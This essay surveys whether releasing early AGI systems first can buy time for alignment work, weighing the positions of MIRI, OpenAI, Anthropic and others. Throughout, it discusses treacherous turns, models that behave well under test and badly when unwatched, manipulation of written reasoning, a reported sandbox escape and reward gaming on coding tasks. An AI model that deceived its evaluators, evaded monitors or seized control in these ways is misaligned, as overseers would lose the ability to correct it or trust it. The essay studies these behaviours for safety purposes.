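# Can the danger from advanced AI be deferred by deploying early systems first?

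## The proposal and the four claims it rests on

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Many people inside those companies, and many of their critics, think that later, stronger systems could cause a catastrophe if nobody learns to control them first. Some would use early, weaker systems now and finish the safety work with what they learn from those systems, while others would finish the safety work before anyone builds or spreads capable systems. The first plan defers the hardest part of the problem until researchers have more to work with.

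### Terms

AGI has no agreed threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at human level, while a stricter one requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A system that could do the work of a competent bookkeeper, programmer and paralegal would come close to the looser definition. "Early AGI" means the first such systems.

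Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has studied the dangers of such systems for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* sets the lower bound for their abilities at those of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests and the assistant deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, distinguishes whether a system tries to reach the goal it is given from whether it holds to general principles in situations unlike its training. Pachocki considers the second more important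 in the long run because smarter systems will face more and more such situations.

*Timelines* are estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists, so someone who expects it in 2030 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2050. *Takeoff* is the passage from early AGI to superintelligence, which takes months or less if it is fast and years or decades if it is slow. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that people now disagree more about takeoff than about timelines. Those who expect a fast takeoff think AI that fully automates AI research will become vastly superhuman within months. Those who expect a slow one think this also requires automated factories and chip plants, and so will take years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, only somewhat quicker research. People who agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 can therefore disagree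 about how much danger will follow.

In this loop, called *recursive self-improvement*, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A mild form already exists, since models write code and prepare training data for their successors. The stronger form, in which AI does all or nearly all of the work, could make takeoff fast.

An *overhang* is a stock of unused hardware or ideas that would let capability jump once development starts or resumes. If governments banned large training runs for five years while chip factories kept working, the first developer to resume could train on five years' worth of extra chips at once.

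*Iterative deployment* means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and correcting faults as they show up in use. A developer might first release a model that only answers questions, see how people trick it into giving dangerous instructions, and fix that weakness before releasing a model that can operate a computer.

### The case for deferral

The proposal starts from the view that theory can predict only some of the ways AI will fail, since nobody has foreseen every failure of a complicated technology and AI has often surprised its makers. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* therefore treats safety as an experimental science. It assumes that progress is continuous enough for people to learn something from each system about the next. Early systems suit this approach because their mistakes are small enough to repair. OpenAI had already argued in *Planning for AGI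 and beyond* (2023) that using weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right".

Society also gets time to adjust. Legislators can write rules for something they have seen, and banks and hospitals can strengthen their computer systems against attackers who are still fairly weak. Some supporters add that if an early AGI needs many scarce chips, few copies can run at once, which limits the damage.

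A further argument, which has become stronger as models have improved, is that people may need AI's help to solve alignment at all. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from 2026, states this directly and gives March 2028 as the date by which AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. On this view, researchers would use early systems to help with their work as well as study them. Waiting also carries risks, because less careful developers may carry on. Pachocki considers the need for defences against other people's AI the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly.

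### The four claims

For deferral to work, four things have to be true.

- The **harmlessness claim**: early systems are too weak, or too short of hardware, to cause a catastrophe.
- The **gap claim**: enough time will pass between early systems and dangerous ones to finish the safety work.
- The **learning claim**: what developers learn from early systems will still hold for much stronger ones.
- The **pace claim**: deploying early does not itself shorten the time left by more than it is worth.

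A hypothetical example shows how the four claims fit together. A company finishes an early AGI in 2030. It expects dangerous systems six years later, and estimates that making them safe would take seven years if it didn't release the early one. It expects to learn enough from releasing the early system to cut the seven years to five, and expects the release to bring the dangerous systems forward by only six months. The company would then have five and a half years to do five years of work, so the plan would succeed with six months to spare.

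Let *T* be the gap without deployment and *W* the safety work needed without it, both in years. Deployment reduces the work by *s* and the gap by *d*. The company finishes in time if *T* − *d* ≥ *W* − *s*, and deployment improves its position only if *s* is greater than *d*.

The proposal fails in a different way depending on which claim is false. If the harmlessness claim is false, someone could use the released system in 2031 to shut down a continent's power grids, and the rest of the schedule would no longer matter. If the gap claim is false, the company and its rivals use the system for AI research, and dangerous systems arrive after eighteen months, with three and a half years of safety work still to do. If the learning claim is false, the company completes its five years on schedule, but it has developed its methods on systems that could not evade them. The stronger system passes every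 test, then behaves differently once it can get away with it. This may be the worst of the four cases, because the company believes its safety work is finished.

It is less obvious how the pace claim could fail. Suppose releasing the system attracts so many customers, investors and imitators that dangerous systems come three years sooner instead of six months. The company then has three years to do five years of work and falls two years short. If it had kept the system in the laboratory, it would have fallen only one year short.

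The plan needs all four claims to be true, so someone can be fairly confident in each and still have low confidence in the plan. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. But they are probably not independent. A fast takeoff would shorten the gap and leave fewer intermediate systems to learn from, so those two claims are likely to both be true or both be false. Even if the plan fails, a catastrophe isn't certain, because alignment could need much less work than the company assumed.

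### The opposing position

Opponents hold that alignment has to come before capable systems exist or spread. MIRI takes the most severe version of this position and wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until people know how to align it. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", which would have governments track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if there is no aggressive policy response.

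Both camps want alignment before superintelligence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that obviously no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. The camps disagree about whether it is safe to learn how to do this with early AGI.

MIRI rejects the gap claim because it sees no reason for progress to pause at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. (Most research lacks Go's fixed rules and exact score, so AI may progress more slowly there.) MIRI also rejects the learning claim. It argues that many of the relevant problems do not appear in systems too weak to do serious harm, so developers would have to succeed on the "first critical try" with a system that could seize power. MIRI compares relying on weaker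 systems to watching a candidate for high office play a board game to judge whether they would abuse power, because the candidate knows that the power is not real and that someone is watching.

MIRI concedes more on harmlessness, accepting that some systems are too weak to be a threat, but it doubts that anyone can tell in advance which system will be the last harmless one. Its objection on pace is also indirect. Shutting AI down becomes more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it, so deployment may remove the option of stopping later even if it doesn't speed up AI development.

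OpenAI and MIRI disagree perhaps most sharply over who should do the alignment research. OpenAI expects to need AI for it, whereas MIRI considers it unsound to give such work to systems that nobody has yet aligned. They also disagree about the burden of proof. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* says that OpenAI's plan relies on unproven assumptions and that the company should take responsibility for proving them.

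Someone can reject deferral without sharing MIRI's pessimism, because doubting any one of the claims is enough. Some of the plan's supporters have also become more cautious. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would in effect create by rule the gap that the original proposal relied on finding.

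### Training, internal use and release

"Deployment" happens in stages, although people often discuss it as one event. A company first trains a model, producing a file of numbers, the weights, that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Its staff then use the model internally, often to help build the next one. The company may later release the model to the public, either as a service it can switch off or as an open-weight model, whose published files nobody can recall.

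METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that danger can arise at each stage. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as training has produced them. During internal use, employees can misuse the model in secret, and a misaligned model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers. After release, outsiders can misuse it too. METR adds that a company can end the risks from public release or internal use by stopping either one, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

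Events in 2026 illustrate the distinction. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. The following month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic acted on the two earlier stages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve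 later ones.

Company rules have moved in the same direction. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

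The four claims apply to these stages differently. Harmlessness has to hold from training onwards, and it can fail before a system counts as AGI, since Sarma and colleagues note that a system without general intelligence can still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology. The gap depends heavily on internal use, where AI speeds up AI research, so a company can lose the time it was counting on even if it releases nothing. Release matters most for the pace claim, because it attracts money and competition.

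Developers learn from all three stages. Public use exposes faults that they would not think to look for, but some lessons come earlier. Pachocki says that OpenAI saw the value of reading a model's written-out reasoning for signs of misbehaviour while it was still developing its first reasoning models. To the extent that such lessons are the ones that matter, a developer could learn them without a public release.

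### Which evidence bears on which claim

Nobody has yet seen an early AGI become a superintelligence, so the evidence on the gap and learning claims is mostly indirect. The claims about harmlessness and pace are somewhat easier to check against events.

| Kind of evidence | Claims | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about weak and strong systems | Learning | Does a system that cannot escape control tell developers anything about one that can? |
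| Arguments about early deployment | Pace | Does release use up an overhang safely, or mainly attract money and rivals? |
| Mathematical growth models | Gap | How long does takeoff last under stated assumptions? |
| Hardware measurements | Harmlessness, gap | Who can run advanced AI, how many copies, and for how long does that stay limited? |
| Measurements of AI's part in AI research | Gap | How strong is the self-improvement loop already? |
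| Forecasts and surveys | Gap | Will progress stall, and when? |
| Experiments on alignment | Learning | Do methods that work on weaker models still work on stronger ones? |
| The record of deployment | Harmlessness, learning, pace | What harm has occurred, and which faults came to light only through use? |

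## Arguments about whether lessons from weak systems hold for strong ones

Critics of deferral accept that developers learn from weak systems, but doubt that those lessons still apply to a system so strong that a mistake with it would be irreversible.

### Good behaviour under test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which automation becomes safer as it becomes smarter. Driverless vehicles crash less, military robots hit fewer bystanders, and after years of such data engineers conclude that smarter systems are safer. One group then tests a general AI in a sandbox and lets it out because it behaved better each time they made it more intelligent. Once the AI is strong enough to win, it turns against them, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*.

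The argument has three premises: developers judge a system by its behaviour in the sandbox; a system with bad goals will behave well there if it understands that good behaviour leads to release; and at some point after release, it will be too strong for anyone to stop. Therefore good behaviour in the sandbox doesn't show that release is safe. The argument depends most on the second premise. Bostrom, in a passage quoted in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021), says that friendly and unfriendly systems alike have reason to behave well while they are in the sandbox.

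How much a passed test should raise developers' confidence in a system depends on how often a misaligned system would also pass. Suppose developers think a new system is as likely to be aligned as not, and that an aligned system always passes their tests. If a misaligned system passes 10 percent of the time, a pass should raise their confidence that the system is aligned from 50 to 91 percent. If a misaligned system passes 99 percent of the time, a pass should leave their confidence barely above 50 percent.

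The second number applies only if the system already deceives well when developers first test it for deception. MIRI itself observes that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators do it badly. Developers would get a warning that the engineers in Bostrom's scenario never had. MIRI worries, however, that people will see these clumsy attempts and decide the behaviour is no threat.

Bostrom also describes a turn that needs no deception beforehand. In his example, a project gives an AI the goal of making its sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only in ordinary ways, such as answering questions well and earning money. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which serves the same goal better. This version seems harder to answer than the first, because the early system had no hidden intentions that better lie detection could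 have found.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out a more general objection in the institute's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect failure. He defines the "first critical try" more exactly, as the first time developers run a system so capable that it will kill everyone if it is unaligned. He expects that people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Adler contrasts AI with spaceflight, where a team that fails to land a spacecraft can try again after spending a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

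Yudkowsky argues that above some critical level of capability, an unaligned system kills everyone, so nobody can correct it afterwards. Developers must therefore do their training and testing below that level. In his view, a system above the level has options that no weaker system had, and the alignment it acquired below will not survive the change, so the first system to cross the level will be unaligned. The first two steps nearly follow from the meaning of "critical". The argument depends almost entirely on the third, which Yudkowsky supports in several ways.

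One argument is about the order in which problems appear. A system may tend to look aligned in order to deceive its programmers. If we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem appears at a typical time, so about half of all alignment problems appear after it. We shouldn't rely much on this guess because it is made from ignorance, but it explains why Yudkowsky expects the worst problems to arise in systems that can already mislead the people studying them.

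Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, and for most of our history human desires served that end fairly well. Then people acquired contraception and many other technologies in a short period, and many of the conditions that had made those desires serve that end failed together. Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in AI capability to disrupt alignment in the same way. He answers the objection that machine training differs from natural selection by saying that evolution is the only recorded case of such a process producing general intelligence. That is a reason to take the example seriously, but a single example is weak support for near-certainty.

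Yudkowsky's third supporting argument is that abilities should carry over to new situations more reliably than good goals do. Training corrects a system's false beliefs about the world because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal if the system behaves correctly in every training case. This seems the best of the three arguments because it gives a mechanism that researchers can look for in existing systems.

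MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) extends the argument that behaviour in safe settings proves little. It holds that a theory is also unlikely to predict, from a system's training, how the system will act when it has a real chance to take over. MIRI accepts that such a theory is possible in principle, but argues that people could test it only once, in the real situation, where an error would mean extinction. This assumes that a theory deserves little trust until someone has tested it in the situation that matters.

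The forum post *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* points out that engineers don't build the same bridge a hundred times before trusting the blueprints, and that physicists knew before setting off a nuclear explosion that it would not ignite the atmosphere. On this view, the first critical try need not be the first attempt at the method. A commenter replies that many space probes have failed despite brilliant engineers and huge budgets.

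The post also argues that strict limits on a weak system can hold for a strong one. The program AlphaGo, for example, became better than any human at Go and still only played Go. But AlphaGo could only choose moves on a board, whereas companies build general systems to do many kinds of things. The bridge comparison is better, though it requires a theory as reliable as structural engineering. Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned to new situations, and thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. MIRI's premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but developers cannot yet rely on exceptions to it.

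### Where trial and error breaks down

People who doubt the learning claim often have deception or a fast takeoff in mind. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, treats these as only two of the ways learning can fail. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth reasons that if this loop works for alignment, humanity probably survives, because companies fix the faults they can see. He concludes that catastrophes will happen mainly where the loop fails, and that researchers should concentrate on those cases.

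This is plausible as advice about where to direct effort, but it does not establish how likely the loop is to fail. Wentworth considers failure close to certain. An argument against deferral would depend on that estimate, which Wentworth supports mainly with examples.

In one of them, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the programs fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its output, similarly fixes some faults and makes the rest harder to see. In one case, a system learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that human raters thought it had grasped the ball.

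In another example, a person asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works. The person never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb, so the AI never mentions that this is easy. Leaded petrol is a real example. Engines ran better on it, and only a large laboratory test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. Finally, some goals are hard to measure. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Bob would be right to do so.

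A commenter on the post objects that RLHF can partly work. It fixes some problems and hides others, so what matters is whether it fixes enough of them. Wentworth answers that companies will use RLHF anyway, so alignment researchers gain nothing by working on it. That may be right about research priorities, but it doesn't show that the loop fails. The commenter also notes that Wentworth takes the point about measurement from Paul Christiano, who thinks the effect is much less dangerous. The examples show that learning can fail even when AI is honest and progress is slow, but they don't justify near-certainty that it will. Leaded petrol also partly supports deferral, because people did eventually find the harm, though it took them decades.

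### What continuity does and does not provide

OpenAI's reply starts from its current view that the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It used to think AGI would arrive in one discontinuous moment, when systems went from solving toy problems to changing the world. People who expect such a moment can only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse.

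Developers can learn from one system how to make the next one safe only if capability grows in small steps and each step only slightly changes how systems fail. The second condition is more doubtful, and OpenAI hedges on it, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) state the first premise more exactly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. They conclude that developers can test their safety methods repeatedly and find mistaken assumptions as capabilities improve. They also conclude that developers need to plan only for the capabilities that might plausibly arise over the next several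 increases in scale, and can leave more powerful ones for later. They accept that this plan would probably fail without continuity. If AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they think it very likely that some major unforeseen problem would arise.

Shah and colleagues' assumption doesn't limit how fast progress can happen in calendar time. They consider recursive self-improvement plausible, which would leave people very little time to react. Suppose developers need ten rounds of testing between current models and dangerous ones. Each round can last about ten weeks if the transition takes two years, but only six days if it takes two months. The learning claim can then fail because the gap claim has failed, even though no single step was large. Shah and colleagues answer that AI may have to take over more of the safety work. They cover systems up to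 the level of the top one percent of skilled adults and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future research.

OpenAI's second premise faces a problem that smaller steps alone cannot solve. A misaligned AI might try to seize control only when its chance of success exceeds 90 percent. If that chance is 5 percent in the first generation and rises by ten percentage points with each new one, nine generations will behave perfectly and the tenth, at 95 percent, will try to seize control. Its behaviour would change suddenly even though its capability grew smoothly. But some real systems would misjudge their chances and try too early, and thousands of copies would give developers many opportunities to catch one doing so. Whether smaller steps help therefore depends on how many premature attempts occur and how people respond to them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz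 doubts that people will respond in time, because AI is growing exponentially and those who wait for effects they can already observe will act too late.

### Correcting early AGI without understanding it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a narrower use of trial and error that doesn't require a full theory of alignment. It compares the approach to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer trains a model and audits it in several ways, for instance by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause and retrains from an earlier stage. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and may retrain it again if monitoring reveals a problem.

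This works only if the process soon produces a model that shows no warning signs and such a model is very probably aligned. Anthropic offers some evidence from its own models. Tests on unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 showed that it was gaming its coding tasks, and changes to its training partly corrected this. Up to 2025, Anthropic had seen essentially no case of naturally arising misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The second condition matters more, because a developer can see when the warning signs stop but cannot directly observe whether that means the model is aligned.

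Each new attempt to train an aligned model is another chance for a misaligned one to pass every test. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model, and each test independently misses it 30 percent of the time. With three tests, a model passes all of them in 2.7 percent of attempts, so the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is about 24 percent. With six tests, that chance is below 1 percent. Anthropic thinks that a developer with many excellent tests might repeat the process thousands of times, while one with two or three might go wrong after a handful of attempts. But the calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, and the extra tests add nothing if one trick defeats all six.

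One part of the case has weakened since 2025. Anthropic argued that a model would struggle to evade every test, partly because it would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and could do little reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki reports that newer models are much smarter even without written reasoning, and are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. OpenAI's tests show that the company can rely less and less on reading that reasoning.

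Anthropic expects both conditions to start failing once systems become substantially superhuman, and hopes that human-level systems will have automated much of the safety research by then. So the lessons have to hold only up to roughly the level of a human expert, which makes the learning claim much easier to defend. But the plan then depends on those expert-level systems doing honest and competent research on their successors.

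### If the design changes

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Harvard computer scientist Barak (2025) argues that lessons should carry over because future AGI will to a large extent be a scaled-up version of current models. For the same reason, Barak doubts methods that show no sign of working on current models. Barak does not favor simply waiting, however, and uses a comparison with aviation to argue that AI safety will not take care of itself.

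Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. It took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100, halving them roughly every seven and a half years. At that pace, a decade would remove only about 60 percent of the danger. Barak lists two ways in which AI is harder. First, AI may go from the equivalent of a bicycle to that of a spaceship within a decade, so there aren't 50 years to make it safe. Second, aviation has a clear measure of success, whether the plane landed safely, while a general system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Bostrom's argument suggests a third difference, which is that an AI, unlike an aircraft, might behave better when inspectors are watching.

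Barak's reason fails if AGI comes from a different kind of system, as Dileep George expects. George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious and later moved to Google DeepMind, thinks large language models are like airships, impressive for their time but eventually beaten by another technology. George is trying to work out the learning algorithm of the human cortex. In a podcast interview, George suggested that AGI will develop gradually and that people will notice problems and adapt to them.

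In a long reply, Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, agrees with George about language models and the cortex, but wants researchers to solve alignment for brain-like AI before anyone finishes designing it. Part of the reason is that, Byrnes argues, human drives such as hunger and the wish for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so someone could understand the cortex completely and still not know how to give an AI good motives. Byrnes also thinks researchers already know enough about the algorithms of brain-like AI to start on the problem.

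Byrnes argues that most gradual progress will attract no attention. A new algorithm that works less well than language models will look like an academic curiosity until it overtakes them, and by then it may be a couple of years from being dangerous, or already dangerous. Existing chips and software would speed up the last stages of its development. Byrnes adds that danger can grow without a visible increase in trouble, since people who plan a coup generally wait until they expect to succeed rather than making weaker attempts first.

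George could answer that AGI will cause small problems before it causes large ones. Byrnes expects this answer, and replies that people may fix each small problem narrowly, or conclude from its small size that there is nothing to fear. Similarly, in early 2020, commentators compared COVID-19 deaths so far with flu deaths while the epidemic was growing exponentially.

The exchange is somewhat one-sided, because George only made remarks in an interview and Byrnes had to guess at much of the reasoning behind them. Events since have favoured Barak's assumption over the one that George and Byrnes share. According to Pachocki, reasoning models built on language models now carry out research projects and are starting to advance science. But such models could invent a different AI design, and lessons about language models might not apply to it. In that case, Byrnes's advice to work on motives first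 would be useful even if language models are the first AGI.

### Whether safety work only postpones a larger failure

Everyone cited so far assumes that making early systems safer is good. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) question this with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so giving it to her would be wrong.

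The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, where "failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not make AI safer. The philosophers offer it as a puzzle in which the reasoning seems sound but the result is unwelcome, and they invite readers to find the faulty premise.

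The philosophers consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Those who favour mitigation reject the second because people can limit the damage of a failure. The third group, called holists, consider what happens after the first failure. Some say that people learn from it, others that the benefits of AI outweigh it, and others that a final catastrophe is coming anyway, so we should at least prevent the smaller ones before it.

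Cappelen and colleagues respond mainly by pointing to three features of AI. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Second, near-perfect safety requires great precision, unlike causing damage, which requires none. Third, even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will sometimes be ahead by chance, and this does more harm the later it happens.

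The first premise seems the weakest. Suppose that without safety work a failure is certain and kills 20,000 people, while with it the first failure comes from a stronger system and kills two million. The safety work makes the expected death toll a hundred times higher if failure is still certain, and lowers it only if it cuts the chance of failure to below 1 percent. Limits on reliability mean that failure remains possible, and perhaps likely over a long enough period, but they don't make it certain to happen before people find better methods or stop building stronger systems. The example is still a problem for supporters of deferral, because when harm grows this quickly with power, safety work that merely halves the chance of failure isn't enough.

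The argument also leaves out the kind of learning that deferral relies on. Supporters of deferral hope to learn from faults that kill nobody, which the philosophers' definition does not count as failures. The philosophers answer the objection that people learn from failures by saying that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. That assumes one climb teaches nothing useful for the next, which is the point in dispute. They admit in a footnote that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a severe failure would end all climbing for good but a mild one would not. The argument still supports a warning against suppressing small failures without removing their causes, the mistake made by Wentworth's executive with the dashboard. Safety measures that do this let a system become more powerful while its developers learn less.

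### What would have to be true

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could prepare for later problems by producing them early. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee all the problems, produce them, and find solutions in the laboratory that still work later. These requirements and the arguments above suggest five conditions for the learning claim, and experiments could support or undermine each one.

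1. Serious faults appear in weak systems, or researchers can produce them there on purpose. A developer could list the faults it expects before training each new model, then count the serious ones that were not on the list. If unlisted faults kept appearing, that would count against the condition.

2. Tests can find faults that a system is trying to hide. One team could build a model with a secret harmful aim, and another could search for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic proposes a similar exercise, in which the first team knows every test and designs the model to evade them. It cautions that if that team fails, this is only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many other ways to be misaligned.

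3. Corrections remove the cause of a fault and do not just teach the system to conceal it. Researchers could correct a fault with one method of detection and then look for it with another that played no part in the training. For a related reason, Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep their monitors out of training.

4. Corrections keep working as systems become more capable. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) already proposed to study how alignment techniques scale, and experiments in which weaker models supervise stronger ones address part of the question. The trend over several model generations matters more than any single success. If a method works on four generations but needs more repair each time, it will probably not survive the fifth.

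5. Good behaviour does not depend on a lack of opportunity. Researchers could give a system what looks like a real chance to escape or seize control, and compare its behaviour when it believes that people are watching with its behaviour when it believes they are not.

The fifth condition is the hardest to test. If a system behaves badly when it gets the chance, the condition is false for that system, but if it behaves well, it may be aligned or it may have realised that the chance was not real. Researchers can reduce this doubt by measuring how often systems recognise a staged situation, though more capable systems will probably recognise more of them. The experiment is therefore most informative for systems up to about human level, which is the range where Anthropic's plan needs it. Confidence that the condition holds for a superintelligence would have to rest on a theory of generalisation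 that nobody has yet.

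## Arguments about whether early deployment buys time or spends it

Lessons from early systems are useful only if enough time remains to apply them, so the pace claim matters even to someone who expects the lessons to hold. Some supporters of deferral defend the claim with the counterintuitive argument that building AGI sooner may leave people more time at the stage when time is most useful.

### Altman's case for short timelines

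Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination of timeline and takeoff speed was for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. He thought that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and that takeoff would probably be slower because less of a compute overhang would have built up. A slow takeoff, he argued, would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

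The hardware argument depends on the fact that chips improve and accumulate whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. If the necessary ideas come early, the first AGI will need a large share of the world's best chips, and anyone who wants a much bigger system will have to wait for new chip factories. If the same ideas come ten years later, the first AGI might run on a small cluster, and its owner could make thousands of copies on the first day.

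Altman qualified the argument in the same essay. He wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that OpenAI would change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. One of the harms he listed was "accelerating an unsafe race", so he accepted that the pace claim could become false. He also suggested that the leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. Such an agreement would create the kind of overhang he wanted to avoid if chip factories kept working while it was in force.

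### Two meanings of "compute overhang"

Readers of the essay disagreed about what "compute overhang" meant, and Altman's conclusion is much easier to defend under one meaning than the other.

Some took "overhang" to mean unused room for larger training runs. In this sense, an overhang exists if someone could discover how to build AGI before developers have trained on as many chips as they could afford. Short timelines then seem to make the overhang bigger. Developers in 2023 could still increase their spending a lot, so a company that built AGI that year could soon have trained a successor on far more hardware.

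Others took it to mean the difference between the hardware that exists when AGI arrives and the hardware that an efficient AGI would need. The first AGI will probably waste a great deal of computing power, and AI researchers, human or artificial, may quickly find more efficient designs. Suppose the first AGI needs 1,000 chips per copy and the best possible design needs 10. In a world with 10 million chips, better software alone could raise the number of copies from 10,000 to a million. If AGI arrived later, when the world had 100 million chips, the number could rise from 100,000 to 10 million. An early AGI therefore has a lower ceiling, as Altman's argument requires. But the number of copies could still grow a hundredfold, and nothing in the example makes that growth slow. On this meaning, short timelines support the harmlessness claim more clearly than they support the gap claim.

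The size of the overhang also depends on how AI progresses. If AGI requires one missing idea, the stock of chips available to exploit that idea grows each year until someone finds it. If capability mostly grows with spending on training, developers use hardware about as fast as they can get it, and little overhang accumulates unless somebody makes them stop. In that case, Altman's argument would count against pauses but would be a weak objection to developing AI at a slower, steady rate.

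### Trading years before AGI for years during takeoff

Hadshar and Lintz tried to state the strongest form of the case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, and they wanted Altman to recognise it as his own. Neither of them worked at OpenAI or fully believed the argument.

They concede that having both long timelines and a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they argue that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. One reason is that the overhang could grow later through new computing technology, a sudden rise in available capital, or a ban on large training runs. The other is that coordination could become harder. When they wrote, only a handful of companies worked at the frontier, all Western and most openly worried about AI risk, and training needed so much hardware that everyone could see who was doing it. Each of these conditions might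 disappear with time.

Even if all this is right, pushing ahead has the drawback of making AGI arrive sooner. Hadshar and Lintz therefore add the condition that time during takeoff must be worth more than time before it. They think it is, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments and the public could respond to AI they had already seen.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose researchers complete one unit of safety work per year before early AGI exists and three per year during takeoff.

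| Course | Years before early AGI | Years of takeoff | Units of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | 3 | 4 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Wait | 8 | 2 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Push ahead, but takeoff is shorter than hoped | 3 | 3 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

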